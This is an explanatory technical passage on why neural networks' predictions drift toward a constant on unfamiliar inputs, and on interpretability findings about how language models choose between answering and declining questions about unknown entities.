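Kang and colleagues first illustrated the pattern on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each set has ten classes. They trained networks on unaltered images, then tested them on 6s rotated by increasing angles and on automobiles with increasing noise. As the images became more distorted, the average prediction moved toward the OCS with both the cross-entropy and the Gaussian loss.

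The behavior of the cross-entropy networks has a simpler explanation. If OOD inputs merely move all the logits closer to zero, softmax gives more nearly equal probabilities, and equal probabilities are also the OCS when the classes are equally common. The network might have no tendency toward the label frequencies themselves.

The Gaussian networks are evidence against this explanation. Their predicted variance rose as the images became more distorted, but shrinking outputs should have made it fall. This argument depends somewhat on how a network represents its uncertainty. For example, if it outputs ln σ, then σ moves toward 1 as the output shrinks to zero, which could be an increase.

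The predicted mean provides a second check. Suppose the labels are the class numbers 0 to 9, all equally common. The OCS then has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. Automobiles are class 1 in CIFAR10, so the predicted mean for a noisy automobile would rise from 1 toward 4.5 if the network approached the OCS, but fall toward 0 if its outputs merely shrank.

### Tests on eight datasets

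The main experiments used eight training datasets, with test inputs that differed from the training inputs in various ways.

| Training data | OOD test inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs | The same classes with artificial corruptions | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet photographs in 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome product images | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
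| BREEDS living-17 images | Different subclasses of the same 17 classes | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 images | Different subclasses of the same 26 classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| SkinLesionPixels medical images | Images of patients from another country | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace photographs, labelled by age | Blurred faces | VGG-style network |

The image networks were all convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across an image. DistilBERT is a compact pretrained language model that uses the transformer architecture, as large language models do.

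For the six datasets with class labels, the researchers trained one set of networks to classify inputs with cross-entropy loss and another to predict the reward for each possible choice with squared-error loss. SkinLesionPixels and UTKFace have numerical labels, so their networks used the Gaussian loss.

To measure how far a test set was from the training data, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to tell the two apart. For images, they converted each picture into features with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, then fitted a linear classifier to equal numbers of training and test images. The *OOD score* is the average probability this classifier gives that a test image came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For reviews, they used a DistilBERT classifier instead.

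For the networks that predict probabilities, the researchers measured how far predictions were from the OCS using KL divergence, averaged over the test set. With ten equally common classes, a prediction that gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly is 2.22 from the OCS. Giving one class 50% and splitting the rest evenly reduces the distance to 0.51, and giving every class 10% reduces it to zero. For the reward-predicting networks, the researchers used the average squared distance.

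They trained each network five times and compared its predictions on held-out data from the training distribution with those on the OOD test sets. As the OOD score rose, predictions moved closer to the OCS, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift. The paper shows these results as plots, and its appendix gives exceptions, such as images altered to fool a network. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, accept the result but note that a regression network with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation can diverge instead. They consider drift to the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurdly large one.

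The cross-entropy results add less than the number of datasets suggests. When K classes are equally common, the distance to the OCS is ln K minus the entropy of the prediction, so approaching the OCS is the same as becoming less certain. These tests extend Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding to more kinds of image, but in such cases they can't show whether predictions approach the label frequencies or a uniform guess. The reward and Gaussian networks provide more specific evidence because a uniform guess would not produce their constants.

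The evidence from text is also limited. Amazon reviews are the only text dataset, and the researchers kept only the misclassified OOD reviews to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they make mistakes, even on ordinary inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a film-review classifier's confidence separated its correct answers from its mistakes fairly well, scoring 82% on the same scale, where 50% is chance. Selecting mistakes could therefore bring the average prediction closer to the OCS even if the new users wrote exactly like the old ones.

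### What the two measurements can miss

The OOD score measures whether a classifier can tell two sets of inputs apart, so a high score does not always mean that a network will struggle with the new set. Kang and colleagues describe a test set whose inputs resemble the training inputs but all share one feature. Suppose 5% of the photographs in a training set were taken at night, and the test set contains only night photographs. A classifier could easily separate the sets, giving a high OOD score, but the network may have learned to handle night photographs well.

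The distance to the OCS has a different problem because it depends on the labels in the test set. The researchers warn that comparisons are informative only when the datasets have roughly the same label distribution. For example, if the mean age in the training data is 40 and everyone in the test set is 40, a perfect squared-error network will match the OCS by predicting 40 every time, but only because 40 is the correct answer.

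The optimal constant solution (OCS) can also be overconfident when the test labels differ from the training labels. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) trained networks to count cells in synthetic microscope images. The training images contained 50 to 150 cells, and the test images contained 1 to 200. If all the training counts are equally common, the OCS is a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of about 29. Its 90% interval runs from about 52 to 148. If the test counts were also evenly spread, this interval would contain just under half of them, so even a network that had moved all the way to the OCS would be overconfident.

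Gustafsson and colleagues also created SkinLesionPixels, a dataset for estimating how many pixels of an image show a skin lesion. The training images came from Austria and the OOD test images from Australia. The researchers adjusted each method's 90% intervals to contain exactly 90% of the true values on held-out Austrian images. On the Australian images, the intervals from the best of five common methods contained only about 82%. So a predicted spread can grow on OOD inputs, as Kang and colleagues found on this dataset, and still be too narrow.

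### Choosing a loss so that the constant is cautious

A workshop version of the paper was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. The later title replaced "cautiously" with "predictably", which fits the results better because the loss and labels determine how cautious the constant is. If developers can work out the constant in advance, they may be able to choose a loss for which it is a safe action.

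Kang and colleagues tested this with selective classification, in which a system can name a class or abstain. They set the reward at +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. If the system has probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), so it should answer only when p is above 80%.

They compared two ways of training such a system on CIFAR10. The first trains a network with squared error to predict the reward for each of the ten classes and for abstaining, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The OCS for each action is its average reward over the training data. Any given class is correct for a tenth of the images, so the constant for each class is

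0.1 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The constant for abstaining is 0. A network whose predictions have reached the OCS therefore predicts a loss for every class and abstains.

The system should start to abstain well before its predictions reach the OCS. For a clear photograph of an automobile, an accurate network predicts a reward of +1 for "automobile", −4 for every other class and 0 for abstaining. If its predictions move in a straight line toward the OCS, the predicted reward for "automobile" after a fraction w of the distance is 1 − 4.5w. This falls below zero when w exceeds about 0.22, and the system would then abstain. As the researchers added more noise to automobile images, the predicted rewards approached the OCS and the system abstained more often.

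The second system is a standard classifier trained with cross-entropy to predict the best action. During training, the best action is always to name the true class and never to abstain, so the OCS assigns 10% to each class and 0% to abstaining. As inputs become more unusual, the classifier becomes less certain which class to name but still names one. If its accuracy fell to chance, it would earn −3.5 per image on average.

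Whether the reward-predicting system abstains depends on the rewards and the mix of labels. If the penalty for a wrong answer were −0.1, the constant for each class would be 0.1 − 0.09 = +0.01, slightly better than abstaining, so the system would guess by default. If the penalty stayed at the original −4 but 90% of the training images belonged to one class, the constant for that class would be 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and the system would tend to name that class when given an unusual input. Rewards for language models involve a similar choice.

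Kang and colleagues compared the two systems on CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. They also included an *oracle*, a classifier that abstained whenever its confidence was below the optimal threshold, to give an upper bound on the achievable reward. To make the oracle's confidence match its accuracy, they used Guo and colleagues' temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number. Kang and colleagues fitted this number on the OOD test data, which a developer would not normally have in advance.

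All three systems earned similar rewards on data from the training distribution. As the data shifted further from that distribution, the oracle and the reward-predicting system abstained more often, while the standard classifier never did. The reward-predicting system increasingly outperformed the standard classifier, and its lead was large compared with its gap to the oracle.

The researchers said that better methods for selective classification than reward prediction probably exist. Their comparison omits an obvious alternative, a standard classifier that abstains below 80% confidence without any tuning on OOD data. Such a classifier could also benefit from the drift toward the OCS, because its highest probability would fall toward 10% and eventually cross the threshold, though it might cross too late if the classifier was overconfident. The experiment still shows that two networks with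 similar results on familiar images can act very differently on strange ones, depending on whether the training objective makes abstaining the best constant action.

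## Why predictions become constant, and when they do not

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds numbers called biases that are the same for every input, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU. Kang and colleagues propose that unusual inputs make the result of the multiplication small in the later layers, so the biases largely determine the output. If the biases alone produce something close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), predictions on unusual inputs will move toward it.

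The fading signal and the value of the constant need separate evidence, because a network could lose its signal and still predict a constant far from the OCS.

### How the signal fades

A layer receives a list of numbers for each input, called the input's features. We can picture them as an arrow with a length (or norm) and a direction. A weight matrix stretches arrows much more in some directions than in others, and the directions it stretches most are its top singular vectors. In a trained network, a few directions often account for most of the stretching, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. According to Kang and colleagues, the features of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs lie along them less.

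For example, suppose a weight matrix doubles the first of two features and multiplies the second by 0.1.

| | Ordinary input | Unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (4.8, 1.4) | (1.4, 4.8) |
| Length of the features | 5 | 5 |
| Share of squared length along the top direction | 92% | 8% |
| Features times weights | (9.6, 0.14) | (2.8, 0.48) |
| Squared length of the product | 92.2 | 8.1 |

Both inputs have features of the same length, but the unusual one produces a much weaker signal, which the next layer may weaken further. If each of ten layers passed on 80% of the usual length, about 11% would remain after the tenth.

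The biases stay the same size. Suppose the last layer of an age-estimating network has a bias of 40, and a clear photograph of a 65-year-old produces a signal of +25. If blurring the photograph cuts the signal to +5, the network will predict 45.

### Three measurements

Kang and colleagues looked for this process in a four-layer network tested on rotated digits from MNIST and in a ResNet20 tested on noisy photographs from CIFAR10. They measured three things:

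- *Size of the signal:* They took the average squared length of the product of weights and features on distorted images, and divided it by the same average on images from the training distribution. In the later layers, this ratio fell as distortion increased, and the drop grew from layer to layer.
- *Alignment with the weights:* They calculated the share of the features' squared length that lay along the top singular vectors of the next weight matrix. This share also fell as distortion increased.
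- *Output without a signal:* They set the product to zero at one of the last layers and calculated what the rest of the network would output from the biases alone. The result closely matched the OCS, both for a classifier trained with cross-entropy and for a network trained with squared error to predict rewards.

The match with the OCS is more informative for the reward-predicting network than for the classifier. MNIST and CIFAR10 have roughly equal numbers of images in each class, so the classifier's OCS gives each class about 10%. Biases that had barely moved from zero would produce the same probabilities. The reward network's OCS is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so matching it requires training to have moved the biases to particular values.

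Kang and colleagues found the same trends in a larger network, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. They also tested whether normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network, change the result. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its average and spread over a batch of examples, while layer normalisation rescales all the features of a single example together. They trained versions of a digit network and a photograph network with each kind of normalisation and with none, and the trends were similar in all of them.

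The result with layer normalisation is possible because this operation largely fixes the length of the features but does not control how well they line up with the next weight matrix. The two inputs in the table have features of equal length, but one produces a much weaker signal because its features point in a different direction.

These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't show that the fading signal causes the change in predictions. A more direct test would be to scale the signal from a distorted image back up to its usual size and see whether the prediction moves away from the OCS.

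### Why the biases might be near the OCS

Rubruck and colleagues showed that networks learn the OCS early in training, and they offer one reason why the biases might encode it. In the linear networks they analysed, the stronger a pattern linking inputs to labels, the faster the network learns it. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1. Adding it strengthens the pattern that links the average input to the average label, so the network learns this pattern first.

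This does not guarantee that the biases stay near the OCS. Later training can change them, and the proof covers only simplified linear networks.

Rubruck and colleagues also found that networks without biases can learn the OCS early if the inputs have enough in common. The weights in such a network produce the constant by responding to features the inputs share, and the response depends on how closely an input resembles the average. An unusual input that lacks those features should weaken the constant along with the rest of the signal. A network can therefore pass through the OCS early in training without returning to it on unusual inputs.

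### What the theorems establish

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. It has ReLU layers, no biases and a single output f(x), whose sign decides between two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The network is *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies the output by eight. They assume the network is trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

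Proposition 4.1 concerns inputs from the training distribution. It assumes that the network fits every training example with a margin y·f(x) of at least γ. With high probability, the average length of the features at any layer is then at least

(γ − error)/C₀

where C₀ limits how much the layers can stretch an arrow in total, and the error shrinks as the training set grows. The idea is that a large output needs large features. If the remaining layers can stretch an arrow by at most a factor of 4, an output of 1 requires features of length at least 0.25. This result puts a floor under the signal from ordinary inputs but says nothing about OOD inputs, which could have equally long features.

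Theorem 4.1 covers OOD inputs. It builds on earlier proofs that gradient flow favours solutions that achieve the required margins with small weights. If the network is deeper and wider than the task requires, each weight matrix in such a solution is close to rank one, so it responds to little besides one direction. Suppose the OOD features at some layer have an average length of at most ε along that direction. The theorem then limits the average size of the output, up to a constant factor, to

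C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₂ is another constant.

The theorem assumes that OOD features do not align with the preferred direction. Kang and colleagues consider this likely because training never adjusts the network on OOD inputs, and their alignment measurements support it. The proof also assumes that training finds the best solution to the small-weights problem, although gradient flow guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

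The bound is also too loose to show a collapse in a very deep network. As L grows, its second term approaches 1 and the bound approaches C₀(ε + 1). The output can never exceed C₀ in any case, because the inputs have length at most 1 and the layers stretch them by a factor of at most C₀. An intermediate step in the proof has a tighter term that shrinks to zero with depth, which would better support the paper's interpretation.

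Even if the output collapses to zero, it matches the OCS only when the two classes are equally common. Proposition 4.2 is therefore about a model with a single bias added to its output, and shows that this bias becomes proportional to the sum of the labels of the *margin points*, the training examples with the smallest margin. If the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias has the same sign as the OCS.

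Suppose 700 of 1,000 training examples have the label +1 and the rest have −1. Under the exponential loss e^(−y·f) used in the proof, the OCS is ½ ln(700/300) ≈ 0.42. But if ten margin points have the label +1 and ten have −1, their labels cancel out and the proposition implies zero bias. Even if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the training set, the proposition gives only the direction of the bias. In this idealised training, the weights and the bias keep growing, while the OCS stays at 0.42.

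The theorems show how reversion could arise in a network with two classes and at most one bias. The networks in the experiments had ten or more classes and biases in many layers, so the evidence that their constants match the OCS comes from measurement.

### Unusual inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues found two cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS as inputs became more unusual. In one, they altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones and larger features throughout the network, but the network's predictions on them were further from the OCS. The researchers suggest that the attack makes the features align better with the weights.

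In the other case, they added impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values, to photographs of faces shown to a network trained to estimate age. Blurring the faces made the features in an internal layer smaller and moved predictions toward the OCS. Impulse noise made the features larger and moved predictions away from the OCS, toward older ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring removes this texture, while impulse noise adds something similar.

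Both exceptions support the link between feature size and reversion, since the features grew in each case where reversion failed. They also show that we can't predict reversion from the OOD score alone. An input can be very unlike the training data and still strongly activate the features that the network relies on.

### Straight lines far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can do the opposite of reverting to a constant prediction. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and in each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class's logit changes at a steady rate, and unless the rates are equal, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit.

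Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.1 each time the multiplier increases by 1. The network's confidence is 73% when the gap is 1, 99.3% when it is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10.

The theorem is compatible with a link between small features and constant predictions, because multiplying an input by a large number generally makes its features larger and the biases less important. But it contradicts any general claim that networks revert to the OCS far from their training data.

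Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored training examples. Far from the training data, their signal fades too, but they have no biases to encode the label frequencies, so they give every class nearly the same probability. If 90% of the training labels belonged to one class, the network would still approach equal probabilities, a constant far from the OCS.

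For networks that predict quantities, Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues (2020) that the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line in every direction from the origin. Rocha and colleagues also trained small networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3. The OCS under squared error is 3, the average of x² over this range. Predictions outside the range depended on the activation function, the simple function that each hidden unit applies.

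| Activation function | Predictions outside the training range |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Continue at about the slope reached at the edge. With a slope of 6, the prediction at x = 6 is 27, while the true value is 36. |
| GELU, common in transformers | Keep growing in both directions, to about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200 |
| Sigmoid | Level off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |

None of these networks' predictions approached 3. Rocha and colleagues then trained 15 GELU networks of various widths, and the predictions of 14 diverged in both directions. In the other network, every hidden unit switched off for large negative inputs, so the prediction returned to the output bias. Its signal disappeared in that direction, as in the explanation Kang and colleagues propose.

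### A bounded output need not be the OCS

The sigmoid network gives nearly constant predictions far from its data, but the constants are far from the OCS. Similarly, theorems about layer normalisation show that a network's output stays bounded, but not that it is near the OCS. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output of a fully connected ReLU network grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network prevents this for every training set.

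Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's features from each feature, then divides by their standard deviation. The features (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so a much larger input no longer makes the values in later layers larger.

Ziomek and colleagues prove that the expected output, averaged over random starting weights, is at most

B = N √(C·y_max/λ)

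in size. Here N is the number of training examples, y_max is the size of the largest label, and C and λ depend on the network, with λ also depending on the training inputs. Suppose N = 1,000, y_max = 1, C = 1 and λ = 0.01. The bound is then 10,000, or ten thousand times the largest label. The OCS under squared error is the average label, which lies within this bound, but so do countless other predictions. Ziomek and colleagues derived the bound for the worst case and note that it may be loose in typical ones.

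Their bound also depends on how training finds the weights. They show that even with layer normalisation, some weights that minimise training loss produce unbounded outputs on inputs outside the training data. Low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a bounded output, let alone the OCS.

Training data alone cannot determine how a function behaves outside the range of the data. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) give the example of sin x and a polynomial of degree 9. The two almost coincide between −π and π, but at 3π, sin x is 0 and the polynomial is about 800. The researchers prove that when two such functions differ by little compared with the noise in the data, no test on the training range can reliably distinguish them.

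They also trained a network on sin x over that range and tested it between π and 3π. Its hidden units used tanh, which levels off for large inputs, and its predictions eventually levelled off as well. The average error was 156% of the average size of sin x. The network would have done better by reverting to the OCS, which is 0 here and would have given an error of exactly 100%.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile these results with those of Kang and colleagues by pointing to three factors missing from small regression networks that diverge. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, normalisation keeps features from growing too large, and unusual high-dimensional inputs can produce outputs that come mostly from the biases.

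The number of input dimensions probably matters more than the other two factors, because a prediction confined to probabilities can still put 99.99% on one class, and Kang and colleagues saw their trends without normalisation too. With a single input, moving away from the data means moving along the only direction the network uses. With many features, a change can miss most of the important directions. If a layer has 512 features and its weights respond strongly to 20 directions, a feature vector pointing in a random direction has, on average, only about 4% of its squared length along those 20. Real corruptions are not random directions, as the noisy faces show, but many could still weaken the signal.

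When the data and the architecture don't determine a prediction, it can depend on the random starting weights. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small ReLU networks on two inputs, 0 and 1, with the labels 0 and 1. All the networks learned the two labels but gave different predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, even at the midpoint. They therefore did not all predict the OCS, which gives each label 50%.

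When Müller and colleagues added a little random noise to the training inputs, the networks' predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 became much more alike, because the noise supplied labelled examples in that gap. Unfamiliar fine-tuning examples could have a similar effect on a language model, because they supply labels for questions it cannot answer.

### From unusual images to unfamiliar questions

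In their later study of fine-tuning, Kang and colleagues describe the default answers of language models as similar to reversion in ordinary networks, but with a different constant. The predicted default of a fine-tuned language model, P_unf, reflects only the labels of its unfamiliar examples, whereas an ordinary network's constant reflects all its training labels.

In the experiment with B and C labels, predictions on unfamiliar questions approached P_unf rather than the OCS for the whole training set. A fading signal could still produce this result if the signal is already weak for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. Suppose each logit is the sum of a constant part and a signal that depends on the question. For familiar examples, the signal outweighs the constant part. For unfamiliar examples, the constant part largely determines the prediction, so training would fit it to the labels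 of those examples, and predictions would approach P_unf as the signal fades.

This account is speculative. A model might instead represent whether it recognises a name and use this to choose between two kinds of response, without any overall loss of signal. Llama 2, the model used in the main fine-tuning experiments, also has no biases in its linear layers, so the constant part would need a different source. It could come from whatever the prompts have in common, such as their wording, much as the networks without biases in Rubruck and colleagues' study learned a constant from features shared by all inputs.

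A question about an obscure person also differs from a corrupted photograph because it lacks only the information linked to the name, whereas heavy noise affects the whole image. If a signal fades, it should be the one specific to that name, which would fit the made-up professions that Gekhman and colleagues' model produced for McGrew.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured something close to this in two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, then blocked the model's attention to the person's name and recorded how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if it depended on the name at least as much as correct answers did on average, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated wrong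 answers and 7,381 unassociated ones.

When Llama 3 gave an unassociated wrong answer, its internal representation of the name was shorter than for correct answers in nearly all layers, falling to about 95% of the usual length in layers 10 to 15. The representation also overlapped less with the top singular vectors of a weight matrix in the feed-forward layers, a measure that Cheang and colleagues adapted from the study of image networks. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the representations for different people were more alike than for correct answers. The model also spread its probability over more possible answers.

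These results point in the same direction as those for image networks, but the change in length is small. A length of 95% corresponds to a squared length of about 90%, so the name still produces most of its usual signal at those layers. The greater similarity between representations at the end of the prompt is better evidence that the model was relying on what the prompts had in common.

For the associated wrong answers, by contrast, the name representations were almost as long as for correct answers, and the model's predictions were similarly concentrated. A model that strongly links a well-known person to the wrong city would therefore show little loss of signal when asked for that person's birthplace. The unfamiliarity score counts such a question as unfamiliar because the pretrained model gets it wrong, but loss of signal would not push the model toward its default answer here.

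Cheang and colleagues took these measurements from pretrained models, before any fine-tuning. No one appears to have published a study of whether the same changes in length and alignment accompany default answers in a fine-tuned language model. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same questions, with different labels for each copy on the unfamiliar ones, and then removing the name's contribution at a late layer. If the explanation also holds for fine-tuned models, each copy should move toward its own P_unf, even on questions it would normally answer correctly.

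## Inside language models: how recognition selects between answering and declining

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have found signals in several models that distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, as the hypothesis about default answers requires. Changing these signals can make a model decline a question it would otherwise have answered, or invent an answer to one it would otherwise have declined.

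Findings differ on whether answering or declining is the default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, declining seems to be the default, and recognising a name switches it off. In ten open models, a push toward answering builds up first, and a later push toward declining often fails to reverse it.

### Directions for known and unknown names

As a language model processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions match something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. Interpretability researchers call them features, in a narrower sense than when the word refers to the raw numbers in a layer.

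In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that mark whether a model knows about something. They asked the two- and nine-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

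The researchers scored each known-entity feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown entities that did. A feature active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. For unknown-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and kept the top ones, so a feature had to work for songs as well as for players. The top features were in the middle layers. The unknown-entity feature responded to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

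The researchers found these features in the base model, before any chat training, but they also affected the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding a large amount of the unknown-entity feature made the smaller chat model decline almost every time. Editing the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced how often the model declined. When the researchers added the known-entity feature to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model made up an answer.

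Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat fine-tuning reused a mechanism from pretraining. This would make the default answers in the fine-tuning experiments easier to learn, because the model would already have a signal for which names are familiar. Fine-tuning would only have to connect that signal to the response in the labels.

The same features affect recall. Some attention heads move facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names.

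### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, used this approximation to form hypotheses, and tested them by changing features in the real model.

One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When the model simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The researchers traced the start of this apology and found a circuit that works roughly as follows:

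1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
2. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to switch on whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the model recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

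The table shows what happened when they changed some of these features.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken known-answer features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name features | Does not decline |

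The last result does not fit the proposed circuit well, since unknown-name features should promote declining. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism. Their methods gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

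The pickleball answer shows that the default depends on the setting as well as the name. Anthropic had trained Haiku not to guess when acting as the assistant, and the features that switch on "can't answer" respond to the conversation format. We would expect this if fine-tuning had set the default, but the researchers did not compare Haiku with a copy trained to guess.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

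The circuit can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined instead. Without this change, it declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

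Haiku thus seems to treat recognizing a name as evidence that it can answer correctly. This is often right, but it fails for the wrong answers that Cheang and colleagues call "associated", which depend strongly on the name. In Llama 3 8B, these made up 14% of responses about the most popular people and 1% about the least popular.

Cheang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Given one correct answer and one unassociated wrong answer, the best classifier ranked the correct one higher 93% of the time, where chance is 50%. For associated wrong answers, the figure was 69%. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was no better than chance at separating correct answers from associated wrong ones.

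Models may still carry some information about the particular fact. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that separated correct from wrong answers with a score of 73% on the same scale, a much weaker signal than the one for unfamiliar names. The feature also responded to text about undisclosed or unexplained matters.

### Does the model use the signal?

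Adding a very large amount of a feature can change a model's behaviour through pathways that ordinary inputs never trigger, so Che and Li (2026) repeated the Gemma experiment with more natural changes in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. The original method still worked, raising the rate of declining from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. But setting the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its natural range at the last token of the name raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it at the same token to a value higher than any they had observed naturally raised the rate by 12 points.

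They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from one to the other. Giving the known entity the unknown entity's value reproduced only 12% of the difference in declining, again too little to rule out chance.

A single feature may capture only a small part of how a model represents familiarity. Che and Li tested a broader measure, the difference between the model's average internal states for known and unknown entities. Llama 3.1 8B declined about 45 percentage points more often for unknown entities than for known ones. Copying the unknown entities' value on this measure into questions about known entities raised declining by about 40 points, but copying the known entities' value into questions about unknown entities lowered it by only about 3. The signal is therefore nearly enough to make this model decline as often as it does for unknown entities,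 but the model can also decline without it, perhaps because other parts carry the same information. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern. Copying the unknown value reproduced 27% of the difference in declining, and copying the known value removed 61% of it.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a sharper separation between detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer. The direction that perfectly distinguished invented entities from real ones made refusal words less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about to repeat the first piece of the name, and removing the detection signal hardly changed this. A model can therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar without that signal leading it to say "I don't know".

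### Ten models in which answering comes first

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, started from the decision to answer or decline and worked backwards to the parts of the model that produce it. Just before a model writes its first token, every possible token has a logit. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They defined the *commit-abstain margin* as

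Δ(x) = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among declining tokens)

If the best answering token has a logit of 21 and "Unfortunately" has 18, the margin is +3 and the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases.

They measured the margin in ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights each. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about which questions they could answer. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

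The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the attention heads and feed-forward layers, plus a fixed part. To find the components that matter, the researchers multiplied each candidate's output by a scaling factor that could go down to zero. They trained these factors to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with an added push to raise every factor and once with a push to lower every factor. A component belonged to the circuit if its factor resisted the push. The circuit made up between 2% and 12% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

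Nguyen and colleagues then tracked the running total of the contributions through the layers. For unanswerable questions, the total rose toward answering over the first 80% of the model's depth, whether or not the model eventually declined. It then fell sharply for the questions the model declined, but for those it answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the depth and then fell too little to change the outcome.

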